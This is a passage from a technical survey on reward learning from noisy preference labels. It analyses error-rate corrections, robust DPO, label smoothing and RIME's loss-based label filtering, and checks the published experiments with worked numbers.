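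No analysis of the labels alone can detect an error rate above one half. An error probability of $e_x$ with margin $m$ gives the same label probability as an error probability of $1-e_x$ with margin $-m$. For example, a teacher who gets a clear pair wrong 70% of the time produces the same data as one who gets it wrong 30% of the time when the true preference is reversed. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a few trusted answers or a demonstration of the task.

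The condition must hold for each pair, and a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the teacher errs on 5% of answers for nine-tenths of the pairs and on 70% for the rest. The overall error rate is only 11.5%, but a reward model that closely fits the last tenth of the pairs will rank them in the wrong order.

Even when the error rate is below one half on every labelled pair, uneven errors can mislead an agent on pairs that nobody labelled. Suppose the return is the sum of points for speed and points for steadiness. The teacher errs 5% of the time when two clips differ only in speed and 40% of the time when they differ only in steadiness. The agent then learns a speed advantage of 2 as 1.68 and a steadiness advantage of 3 as 0.37. If it has to choose between a gait that is faster by 2 and one that is steadier by 3, the steadier gait is better by 1, but the faster one has a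 learned reward that is higher by 1.31. Direct comparisons between the two gaits would help, as long as the teacher got most of them right.

### Putting the error rate into the likelihood

If $e$ is known and the same for all pairs, the obvious correction is to include labeling errors in the predicted probabilities. The reward model still computes a margin $\hat m$ from its predicted returns, but the loss uses $e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\hat m)$ instead of $\sigma(\hat m)$. With enough data, the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies when $\hat m$ equals the true margin, so the learned margins are no longer compressed.

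Christiano and colleagues used this correction when they introduced the modern form of the method. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so $e = 0.05$, and the probability in the loss is $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\hat m)$. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, which doesn't fall to zero however large the difference in reward.

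The correction limits how much damage one label can do. Under the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts a predicted margin of 10 adds about 10 to the loss. With $e = 0.05$, it can never add more than $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. The label's influence on the reward model, measured by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the predicted margin, falls even more sharply. For a contradicting label, the correction reduces the gradient from 0.88 to 0.60 at a predicted margin of 2, from 0.98 to 0.24 at a margin of 4, and from nearly 1 to less than 0.001 at a margin of 10.

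This acts as a soft filter that nearly ignores labels to which the reward model assigns very low probability. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the correct labels on that pair also have little effect, and training can get stuck. This is less of a danger at the start, when most predicted margins are still near zero.

### A loss that is right on average

The other standard correction changes the loss so that the slips cancel out. Write $L(y)$ for the ordinary loss on label $y$ and $L(1-y)$ for the loss on the opposite label. The aim is a new loss $\hat L$ whose average over the slips equals the ordinary loss on the label before any slip:

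$$(1-e)\,\hat L(y) + e\,\hat L(1-y) = L(y).$$

The same must hold with $y$ and $1-y$ exchanged. These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

$$\hat L(y) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y) - e\,L(1-y)}{1-2e}.$$

We can check the solution by substituting it into the first equation. The terms with $L(1-y)$ cancel, and the terms with $L(y)$ add up to $\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L(y)$, which is $L(y)$.

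In the earlier example, the predicted margin is 2, and the ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label agrees with the prediction and 2.13 if it doesn't. With $e = 0.2$, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If the teacher meant to agree, the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79$, or 0.13, which matches the ordinary loss for the intended label. The correction increases variance, because the gap between the two possible losses grows from 2 to 3.33.

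The negative value points to a more serious problem. For a label that agrees with the prediction, $\hat L$ equals the ordinary loss minus $\frac{e}{1-2e}\,\hat m$, so it keeps falling as the predicted margin grows. With only one label per pair, a network flexible enough to memorise the labels can reduce the loss without limit by becoming ever more certain of every label, including the wrong ones. The corrected loss is right only on average, over many labels that the network has to fit with one reward. Training therefore needs something to prevent memorisation, such as a small network, few training steps or a bound on the predicted rewards.

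### Label smoothing

Label smoothing looks almost the same, with a plus sign where the unbiased loss has a minus:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(y) = (1-e)\,L(y) + e\,L(1-y).$$

Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with $1-e$ and $e$. The predicted probability that minimises this loss is $e + (1-2e)\,q$, where $q$ is the preference probability in the noisy labels. Smoothing therefore applies the noise formula a second time, which preserves the order of the rewards but shrinks the gaps between them further. At $e = 0.2$, label errors reduce a true margin of 2 to 0.99, and smoothing reduces it again to 0.56.

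Smoothing limits the model's certainty. On a pair with a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of that label grows, whereas smoothing with $e = 0.05$ puts the lowest loss at a margin of 2.94. This can reduce overfitting whether or not some labels are wrong, but it doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels on the average label.

The table shows how strongly a single label affects the reward model under each loss when the model predicts a margin of 2 in favour of A and $e = 0.2$.

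| Loss | Pull of a label for A | Pull of a label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Error rate in the likelihood | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Unbiased | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.68 |

Suppose the true margin is also 2, so that 73% of the labels favor A. Under the likelihood correction and the unbiased loss, the effects of the labels for A and B then balance, and the predicted margin stays at 2. The likelihood correction achieves this by weakening the effect of labels for B, while the unbiased loss strengthens the effect of every label by the same amount. Under the ordinary loss, the labels for B have the larger combined effect, so the margin shrinks. Under smoothing, even a label for A reduces the margin, because the prediction is already more certain than the smoothed target.

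### Robust DPO

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the unbiased loss to work on language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss are unchanged, so the same corrections apply.

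Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the resulting policy and the best one. The bound is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Reaching a given quality therefore takes about $\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$ times as many labels as with clean data, which matches the increase derived above for close pairs. The proof assumes that $e$ is known and that the policy's parameters are bounded, which keeps the loss from falling without limit. It also requires the starting model's answers to vary enough to cover every feature that matters.

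In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews given the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and a sentiment classifier supplied the hidden reward. They dropped pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training, and reversed each label with 40% probability. They also trained separate reward models on the same kind of data and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward of the final reviews.

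| Training | Clean labels | 40% reversed, ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss did best in both settings. Smoothing did worse than no correction under DPO but better with a separate reward model, which is the setup used for robots. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which smoothing improved a language model's reward model on noisy data. So smoothing may help in practice even if it compresses the reward further. Limiting the model's certainty may be worthwhile if overfitting does more harm than compression.

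The smaller differences may not be reliable, because the published spreads measure variation between reviews rather than between training runs, and the score of ordinary DPO fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.88 during training. The task also may have needed few labels. If a label at a 40% error rate is worth 4% of a clean one, 10,000 of them are worth about 400 clean ones, yet they were enough to match the clean result, which suggests that a few hundred clean labels would have been enough.

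A second experiment used real human preferences between answers in conversations, from a dataset published by Anthropic. Its error rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They chose 0.1 because it worked best for the unbiased loss, then reused it for smoothing. With Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate improved on the starting model by 51% with the unbiased loss, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing. With GPT-2 Large and a different judge, the figures were 24%, 22% and 18%. The ranking is the same both times, but the gain over ordinary DPO is modest, and both models are small and dated by 2026 standards.

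### Assuming the wrong error rate

Both corrections assume that $e$ is known, constant and below one half. Let the assumed rate be $\hat e$ and the true one $e$. With enough data, either correction leads to the predicted probability

$$\sigma(\hat m) = \frac{q - \hat e}{1 - 2\hat e}.$$

If $\hat e$ is too low, the correction helps but is incomplete. With a true error rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.1, a true margin of 2 is estimated as 1.30, compared with 0.99 without correction.

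Overestimating the error rate does more harm than underestimating it. With an assumed rate of 0.25, a true margin of 2 is estimated as 3.10, and a true margin of 4 gives a probability of 1.08, which is impossible. The teacher is more reliable on such a pair than the assumed rate allows, so no finite margin fits the labels, and the predicted margin grows for as long as training continues. In this example, this happens for every pair with a true margin above 2.40. Both mistakes preserve the order, but a low guess is safer when the rate is uncertain.

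One way to estimate $e$ is to ask the teacher about pairs with an obvious answer, where any error must be a slip. If the teacher gets 20 out of 100 such pairs wrong, the estimate is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04. This method requires someone who knows the answers, and it assumes slips are as common on obvious pairs as on others.

Held-out labels offer another check. If a reward model agrees with a share $a$ of the labels as they were before any slips, its expected agreement with the noisy labels under uniform noise is $e + (1-2e)\,a$. At $e = 0.2$, a model with 90% accuracy therefore scores 74%. A better model still scores higher, so one can compare settings without knowing which labels are wrong. But accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher, while $\hat e$ mainly affects the size of the reward differences. Chowdhury and colleagues chose their value by accuracy on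 test labels. The likelihood of those labels, slips included, would be a more sensitive guide.

Correcting with a single error rate does the most harm when the true rate varies. Suppose the teacher makes no errors on half of the pairs and has a 40% error rate on the other half, and the correction uses the average of 0.2. Without any correction, a true margin of 2 is learned as 2.00 on the reliable pairs and 0.31 on the others. The correction raises the 0.31 to 0.52, but it makes the predicted margin on the reliable pairs grow without limit, which widens the gap it was supposed to close. Losses with a separate error rate for each pair avoid this, if someone can supply the rates.

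### From a wrong reward to a worse policy

Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ at any step. The agent's objective discounts a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so the value of a fixed policy, its expected discounted return, is wrong by at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99 this is $100\,\delta$. A policy trained on the learned reward can fall short of the best policy by up to twice that, $200\,\delta$, because the learned reward may undervalue the best policy by $100\,\delta$ and overvalue the trained one by as much. Yang and colleagues use a bound of this form, plus a term for the imperfections of their learned features.

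In a small example, walking truly earns 1.00 per step and rocking in place earns 0.81. The learned reward is off by 0.1 in each case, giving 0.90 for walking and 0.91 for rocking. The agent therefore rocks and loses 0.19 per step, which adds up to a loss of 19 in discounted return, close to the bound of 20.

The factor of 100 applies to the range of possible returns as well as to the error, so the error stays the same fraction of the range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100, and an error of 0.01 per step becomes an error of up to 1 in the value, which is still 1% of the range. A more important limitation is that $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, including on behaviour that the teacher has never compared.

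The bound can also be far too loose. If uniform noise shrinks every reward to 60% of its size, a reward of 1 becomes 0.6, and with $\delta = 0.4$ the formula allows a shortfall of 80, even though the best policy hasn't changed. To get a useful bound on the effect of noise, one has to rescale the learned reward first and count only the distortion that remains.

Yang and colleagues then show how the reward error shrinks as the number of labels grows, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the compared pairs differ along all of them. This result assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If slips occur and the loss ignores them, more labels bring the reward model closer to the compressed reward instead of the true one, so some error remains no matter how many labels are added.

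### A third of the labels flipped

Learning can succeed even when a large share of the labels are flipped. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how the benefit of a learned reward grows with the number of comparisons. The teacher was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers to the same request. On 128 new requests, they used each learned reward to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest teacher score that the picks reached.

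With error-free labels, this peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since multiplying $M$ by 500 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The trend held, but the share of variance it explained fell from 0.99 to 0.95 for the smallest learner and to 0.96 for the middle one. They did not run the largest learner on noisy labels.

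This is weaker evidence of robustness than the 33.6% suggests. Each condition had its own fitted height and slope, so noise could lower the whole curve without hurting the fit. More importantly, the errors fall mostly on pairs that the teacher scores almost equally, and the ordinary loss already models errors of this kind. If all pairs had the same margin, a flip rate of 33.6% would correspond to a margin of only 0.68. By contrast, a teacher with a constant error rate of 33.6% would mislabel even the pairs with the widest margins that often.

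If slips only reduced the effective number of labels, large datasets would tolerate them well, given the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ trend. At an error rate of 30%, each label on a close pair is worth about a sixth of a clean one. Dividing the number of comparisons by 6.25 lowers $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by about 8% for a dataset of 300,000 and by about 16% for a dataset of 600. The robot experiments, with a few hundred or a few thousand labels, are mostly near the 600-comparison end of that range.

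## Discarding labels the reward model finds unlikely

The corrections above apply one error rate to every label and do not identify which labels are wrong. Other denoising methods try to find the flipped labels, usually by their loss, which is high when a label contradicts a confident prediction by the reward model. Small-loss selection treats labels with a low loss as correct and the rest as suspect. This works only if the reward model correctly predicts preferences that the teacher mislabeled, even though the same teacher supplied all of its training labels.

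### Regular patterns come before exceptions

The evidence that a network can do this comes from image classification. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after giving random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. The networks were large enough to memorise the random labels, but they learned the regular patterns before the exceptions. Their accuracy on held-out images peaked before they had fitted the training labels, and then declined.

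The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) repeats the usual explanation that the gradients from wrong labels partly cancel out early in training. Suppose a teacher compares a fast walk with a slow one in ten similar pairs and prefers the fast walk, but flips three of the labels. At a predicted margin of zero, each label pushes the margin with a strength of 0.5, seven towards the fast walk and three towards the slow one. The net push is 2 towards the fast walk, so the model soon predicts it for all ten pairs, and the three flipped labels have the highest losses. If training continues for long enough, the network learns incidental details that distinguish those three pairs and fits their labels too, after which their losses can no longer be used to identify them.

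Discarding unlikely labels only works if the errors are scattered. If the three flipped labels all fall on pairs where the slow walk is unusually smooth, they form a pattern that the network may learn as early as any other.

An example can also have a high loss early in training because it is difficult, even if its label is correct. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass through the data from 100 starting points, and checked which of 1,000 images it got wrong. With the original labels, it got many images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The difficult images had the same kind of label as the rest, so their high losses came from the images themselves.

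*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that small-loss selection works under three assumptions about label errors. The chance of an error depends on the true category and not on the particular image. Images of a category get their correct label more often than any single wrong one. Each label is more likely on images of its own category than on images of any other. With only two possible answers, as in a comparison, the last two assumptions mean that the error rate is below one half. If a network fits unlimited data of this kind perfectly, correct labels always have a smaller loss than wrong labels that name the same category.

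B-Pref's mistake teacher illustrates the result. With an error rate $e$, the best-fitting reward model gives the better segment a probability of $1-e$ on every pair. At $e = 0.3$, correct labels have a loss of $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36, and flipped labels have a loss of $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. At $e = 0.45$ the two losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so a fairly small error in the model's predictions can give a flipped label a lower loss than a correct one. Gui and colleagues' result also covers imperfect networks, as long as every predicted probability is off by less than $\frac12 - e$. At $e = 0.3$, the better segment's predicted probability can fall from 0.7 almost to 0.5, so the guarantee holds while the model still ranks every pair correctly.

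### RIME's moving cutoff

The simplest selection rule drops a fixed share of the labels, those with the highest losses. This share should match the error rate, which is hard to estimate and, as *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) points out, can differ from one batch to the next. In reinforcement learning, the agent also keeps changing its behaviour, so the newest segments may look unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and even correct labels on them can have high losses.

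Cheng and colleagues designed their method, RIME, for this situation. It builds on PEBBLE and computes its cutoff from the losses themselves. After each batch of new answers, the program sorts all the labels it has collected so far:

1. It computes the loss of each label under the current reward model.
2. If the loss is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label.
3. If the loss is above $3 \ln 10$, or about 6.91, it reverses the label. The model then gives the original answer a probability below 0.001.
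4. It leaves out the labels in between.
5. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, and records the largest loss among them.

A label that the program leaves out in one round can return in a later one, because the program sorts the whole collection again each time. Write $\rho$ for the largest loss from step 5 and $s$ for the standard deviation of the losses. The lower threshold for the next round is

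$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \tfrac12 \rho + c_t\, s.$$

The first two terms come from a theorem about how high the loss of a flipped label must be. The last term is an allowance for uncertainty. When the agent starts to do something new, the losses spread out, $s$ grows, and the program accepts more labels. The weight $c_t$ falls linearly from 3 to 1. This takes 60 steps on the locomotion tasks, out of roughly 150 to 200 passes of reward training on Walker, and 600 steps on the robot-arm tasks. Selection is therefore lenient at first, when the reward model is least reliable, and stricter later.

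Cheng and colleagues reverse labels to avoid wasting them, and say this also makes the reward model's predictions more confident. They reverse a label only when the model predicts a margin of at least 6.9 against it, or about 0.14 per step for a 50-step segment. If the model is wrong about such a pair, the method makes a correct label wrong and then trains on it.

### Starting from a reward for novelty

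The other main part of RIME is a warm start for the reward model. After exploring for novelty, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. The new Q-network then learns from a reward model trained on only a few noisy labels, and the policy learns from that Q-network. With 30% of labels wrong, Cheng and colleagues found that performance on Walker and Quadruped dropped sharply at this point, as the agent lost much of what it had learned about moving.

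RIME uses the exploration phase to train the reward model as well. It rescales the novelty reward to between −1 and 1 and trains the reward model to predict it. All three networks then carry over to the next phase, where the agent keeps pursuing novelty until the teacher's labels change the reward. Cheng and colleagues expect this reward model to evaluate the first labels better than an untrained one would.

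Whether this expectation holds depends on the task. A Walker that moves in many ways is probably closer to walking than one that lies on the ground, so novelty is a reasonable first guess. For a robot that has to hold a cup still, novelty would be a bad guess, and the model would initially rank many pairs in the wrong order. A difference of 0.14 per step is enough for a reversal, and this is less than half a standard deviation of the rescaled novelty reward.

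### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that the loss of every correct label is at most $\rho$. Write $P$ for the probability that the reward model gives to the correct answer on some pair. Then

$$-\ln P \le \rho \quad\text{means}\quad P \ge e^{-\rho},$$

$$\text{so the flipped label has a loss of}\quad -\ln(1-P) \ \ge\ -\ln\!\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.2 and flipped labels have a loss of at least 1.71, so any cutoff between these values separates the two groups. With $\rho = 1$, correct labels can have a loss as high as 1, and the lower bound for flipped labels drops to 0.46. A label with a loss of 0.7 could then be correct or flipped, so no cutoff is guaranteed to separate the groups.

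The two limits meet at $\rho = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, where both labels have a probability of one half. The theorem guarantees a clean separation only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2$, but then $P$ is above one half on every pair, so the reward model already ranks all the pairs correctly. Selection could still keep the model from memorising the flipped labels later, but there are no wrong rankings to fix. When the model ranks some pairs wrongly, and help would be most useful, the theorem does not rule out overlap between the groups. This is a worst-case result, so a cutoff may still sort most labels correctly, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

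The proof also applies the limit $\rho$, which describes correctly labelled pairs, to the pairs with flipped labels. This is valid only if the mislabelled pairs are as easy to predict as the others. Under uniform noise they are, at least before memorisation begins, because the flipped labels fall on a random sample of the pairs.

The premise fails if the teacher errs mainly on close pairs. Suppose the correct labels all belong to clear-cut pairs and have losses of at most 0.2, which puts the cutoff at 1.71. On close pairs, the reward model gives each answer a probability of about one half, so a flipped label has a loss of 0.69 and the program keeps it. The result is worse if the teacher gets a recognisable kind of pair wrong most of the time. The reward model may then learn to predict the wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, which gives the flipped labels a loss of 0.11 and the few correct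 ones a loss of 2.30. In that case, the program keeps the flipped labels and discards the correct ones. Li and colleagues later tested this possibility.

Cheng and colleagues also try to cover pairs that are truly equal, where the correct label is a tie, and this part of their proof contains a mistake. They write $z = e^{-\rho}$ and need the function

$$f(z) = z + \frac{\sqrt{1-4z^2}}{2} - \frac12$$

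to be zero or negative between $z = 0$ and $z = \frac12$. It is zero at both ends, but it rises and then falls in between, so it is positive everywhere else. At $z = 0.3$ the square root is 0.8 and $f$ is $0.3 + 0.4 - 0.5$, or +0.2. In that example, the proof puts the loss of a wrong label at 0.36 or more, when it can be as low as 0.11. The proof for ordinary two-way choices stands, and the mistake teacher never calls a tie, so the main experiments don't depend on the faulty case.

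### What the cutoff does in practice

The program can't compute the theorem's $\rho$ because it doesn't know which labels are correct, so it substitutes the largest loss among the labels it trained on in the previous round. If it wrongly rejected a correct label, that label's high loss is left out of the maximum, and nothing in the formula reveals the mistake.

In the first round there is no previous loss, so the program sets $\rho$ to infinity. The exact bound would then be zero, and every label would look suspect. But the threshold uses $-\ln\rho + \frac12\rho$, an approximation for small $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$ it is close, giving 0.50 instead of 0.46, but above $\rho = 2$ it starts to rise, and at infinity it is infinite. The program therefore keeps every label in the first round, which is sensible but happens only because the approximation is inaccurate for large $\rho$.

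Later on, a high $\rho$ in one round tends to lower the next threshold, which excludes the labels with the highest losses and so lowers $\rho$. If we leave out the allowance for uncertainty and suppose that the largest accepted loss equals the threshold, the rule is stable where $\rho = -\ln\rho + \frac12\rho$, at about 0.70. With the exact bound, it is stable at $\rho = \ln 2$. A label has a loss of $\ln 2$ when the reward model gives it a probability of one half, so the rule tends towards keeping the labels with a probability above one half.

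The values that Cheng and colleagues report fit this calculation. The threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, so the program kept labels with a predicted probability above 38% and 49%, respectively. By the end of training on Button Press, it was keeping almost exactly the labels that agreed with the reward model's ranking of the two segments.

Such a strict rule also removes the labels where the teacher occasionally chose the worse segment, which the reward model needs to learn how large a margin is. At a threshold of 0.972, RIME discards these labels once the predicted margin exceeds 0.5. Experiments with the mistake teacher can't reveal this problem, because that teacher chooses the worse segment only by accident. Experiments with B-Pref's stochastic teacher could, but Cheng and colleagues didn't run any.

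### Results with uniform errors

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. The mistake teacher supplied the labels at five error rates of up to 30%. The table gives averages over all five rates, using the true return for locomotion tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for robot-arm tasks. In Sweep Into, the arm has to sweep a ball into a hole.

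| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50 | 19 | 26 |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86 | 52 | 42 |

RIME did better on five of the six tasks and about the same on Cheetah. The success rates on Sweep Into and Hammer have standard deviations above 40 points, partly because they combine results from easy and hard error rates.

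Three other variants of PEBBLE, all designed to learn from fewer labels, did worse than PEBBLE on every task. One of them, SURF, also trains on unlabelled pairs when the reward model is confident about which option is preferred. Its average return on Walker was 211. Like SURF, RIME's reversal step turns confident predictions into training labels, so SURF's poor result is a reason for caution about that step.

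In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues fixed the error rate at 30% and added standard methods for handling noisy labels to PEBBLE. Two of these limit how much any single label can add to the loss, much as the likelihood correction does. ADT (adaptive denoising training) drops the labels with the highest losses, and the share it drops grows during training to a maximum of 30%.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
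|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36 | 20 |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71 | 18 |
| ADT | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

Label smoothing didn't help here, just as it hadn't in B-Pref. ADT came close to RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, but its maximum of 30% matches the true error rate, which an engineer with a human teacher wouldn't know. The comparison omits the likelihood correction and the unbiased loss, which are both designed for exactly this kind of error, so we don't know whether RIME would beat them.

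PEBBLE's score of 125 on Quadruped also looks too low. Another table by Cheng and colleagues lists 125 as PEBBLE's return with 2,000 labels and 165 as its return with 4,000, the number RIME used to reach 301. With 4,000 labels each, RIME's return is 1.8 times PEBBLE's, rather than 2.4 times.

### Which part of RIME helps

Cheng and colleagues then switched off parts of the method, with five runs for each combination.

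| Parts in use | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93 | 22 |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93 | 26 |
| Dropping and reversing | 688 | 457 | 97 | 65 |
| Warm start and reversing | 886 | 492 | 90 | 35 |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 97 | 51 |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 100 | 80 |

On Walker with 30% errors, the warm start and label sorting together raise the return from 431 to 741, but either one alone helps little. The reward model has only 1,000 labels to learn from on this task, apparently too few for it to sort them accurately without the warm start. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, sorting alone produces most of the gain.

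ADT has no warm start either, so the fairest comparison is with RIME without one. That version of RIME scored 457 on Walker and 65 on Button Press, compared with 572 and 74 for ADT. These differences are well within the variation between runs, but they provide no evidence that RIME's threshold sorts labels better than dropping the worst 30%. RIME's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing what percentage to drop. Testing ADT with a warm start would show how much the threshold formula contributes, but Cheng and colleagues don't report that test.

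Cheng and colleagues show that the threshold has to change during training. The best of five fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 1.3 gave a return of 468 on Walker. A fixed threshold of 0.9, close to where RIME's own threshold ends up, gave 256, which is worse than PEBBLE, a method that doesn't filter labels. A reward model that can't yet tell two segments apart gives both answers a loss of about 0.69, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly every label at the start. RIME avoids this by starting with a more lenient threshold. However, RIME is sensitive to the weight of the uncertainty term, and Cheng and colleagues examined its settings on Walker with 30% errors, one of the conditions in which they then compare it with other methods.

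### More errors, more labels

The main experiments also gave the agent more labels when the error rate was high. Every task had twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above as at lower rates, except Hammer at 30%, which had four times as many (80,000). The results differ when the number of labels is fixed.

| Task and labels | RIME at 10% errors | 20% | 30% | PEBBLE at 10% errors | 20% | 30% |
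|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 100 | 92 | 39 | 93 | 22 | 18 |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 2 | 37 | 20 | 16 |

At an error rate of 20%, RIME performs far better than PEBBLE on all four tasks. At 30%, it loses much of its performance on all of them and falls below PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer. Filtering can stop the reward model from fitting wrong labels only if the model has already learned enough from the rest, and it can't add information that the labels lack. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate improved RIME's results from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 39% to 80% on Button Press, while PEBBLE's rose from 230 to 431 and from 18% to 22%.

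At still higher error rates, extra labels stop helping much. On Walker with 10,000 labels, RIME scored 555 at 40% errors, 313 at 45% and 217 at 50%. Labels with a 50% error rate carry no information, so 217 is roughly what the method scores without a teacher. With 1,000 labels at 45% errors, it scored 164, no better than without a teacher.

A shortage of information doesn't fully explain this decline. RIME scored 555 with 10,000 labels at a 40% error rate, which by the measure used earlier are equivalent to about 290 clean labels. It scored 741 with 1,000 labels at a 30% error rate, which are equivalent to only about 120. The likely reason is that RIME stops sorting labels reliably. If the reward model learns a wrong ranking early, it rejects the correct labels that could have changed that ranking, and adding more labels of the same quality doesn't correct it.

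### Teachers whose errors have a pattern

Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME with four of the other B-Pref teachers, five times each. With the myopic teacher, which gives most weight to the end of a clip, RIME reached a return of 952 on Walker and 688 on Quadruped, compared with 763 and 623 for PEBBLE. With the Equal teacher, which labels close pairs as ties, RIME reached 955 and 784, compared with 931 and 743 for PEBBLE.

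Of the 2024 experiments with scripted teachers, only the one with the myopic teacher has errors that depend on the contents of the clips. RIME did better than PEBBLE in that test, but some of its lead probably comes from the warm start, because it also beat PEBBLE on Walker with the oracle, by 959 to 877, where there are no wrong labels to find. Cheng and colleagues also do not report how many labels the myopic teacher got wrong, and there may have been few if the robot moves steadily through most clips. The Equal teacher never flips a label, so that test measures tolerance for ties.

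The last experiment used the five students mentioned earlier, whose labels disagreed with an expert's reward nearly 40% of the time. They taught the one-legged Hopper to do backflips, using 100 labels in batches of 10. Each student trained a RIME agent and a PEBBLE agent at the same time. The program shuffled the clips from both, so the students didn't know which agent they were judging. They spent about five minutes on the labelling itself, or at most three seconds per pair. RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE, and its agents learned to do consecutive backflips.

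This carefully blinded comparison suggests that RIME is useful with real teachers, but it is weaker evidence that RIME can filter out wrong labels when they make up 40% of the total. Uniform errors at that rate would reduce 100 labels to the value of about three clean ones, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. In simulation, even 1,000 labels with 40% uniform errors weren't enough for Cheetah to run well. The students' labels must therefore have contained much more usable information than their error rate implies. Perhaps many of the "wrong" labels were harmless, either because most disagreements concerned close pairs or because the students shared a standard of their own that also led to backflips.

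### Difficult pairs and wrong labels

Small-loss selection can fail by keeping flipped labels, as in the examples above, or by discarding correct labels that are hard to learn. Image research offers more evidence of the second failure than the robot experiments do. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that every loss cutoff involves a trade-off, because a low cutoff discards many correct labels on difficult images and raising it lets in many wrong ones. They propose tracking the network's confidence during training instead. If its confidence in the given label keeps growing relative to the alternatives, the label is probably correct, even if its loss is still high.

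Correct labels on rare kinds of examples are especially likely to be discarded. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching, which trains two networks that each select low-loss examples for the other. The test used pictures of skin lesions with 20% of the labels wrong, and the chance of an error depended on the image. In the most common category, correct labels had much lower losses than wrong ones. In two of the rare categories, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. A robot's first successful steps are also rare, appearing in only a few early segments, so a reward model trained mostly on falls may give a low probability to the correct label on a pair that includes them.

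It also matters when the loss is measured. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, where the errors depended on the image. At one cutoff, selection by loss recovered 41% of the correct labels after 10 passes through the data but only 18% after 60. Counting how often the network's predictions contradicted a label throughout training worked better, because the count still includes early disagreements after the network has memorised the label.

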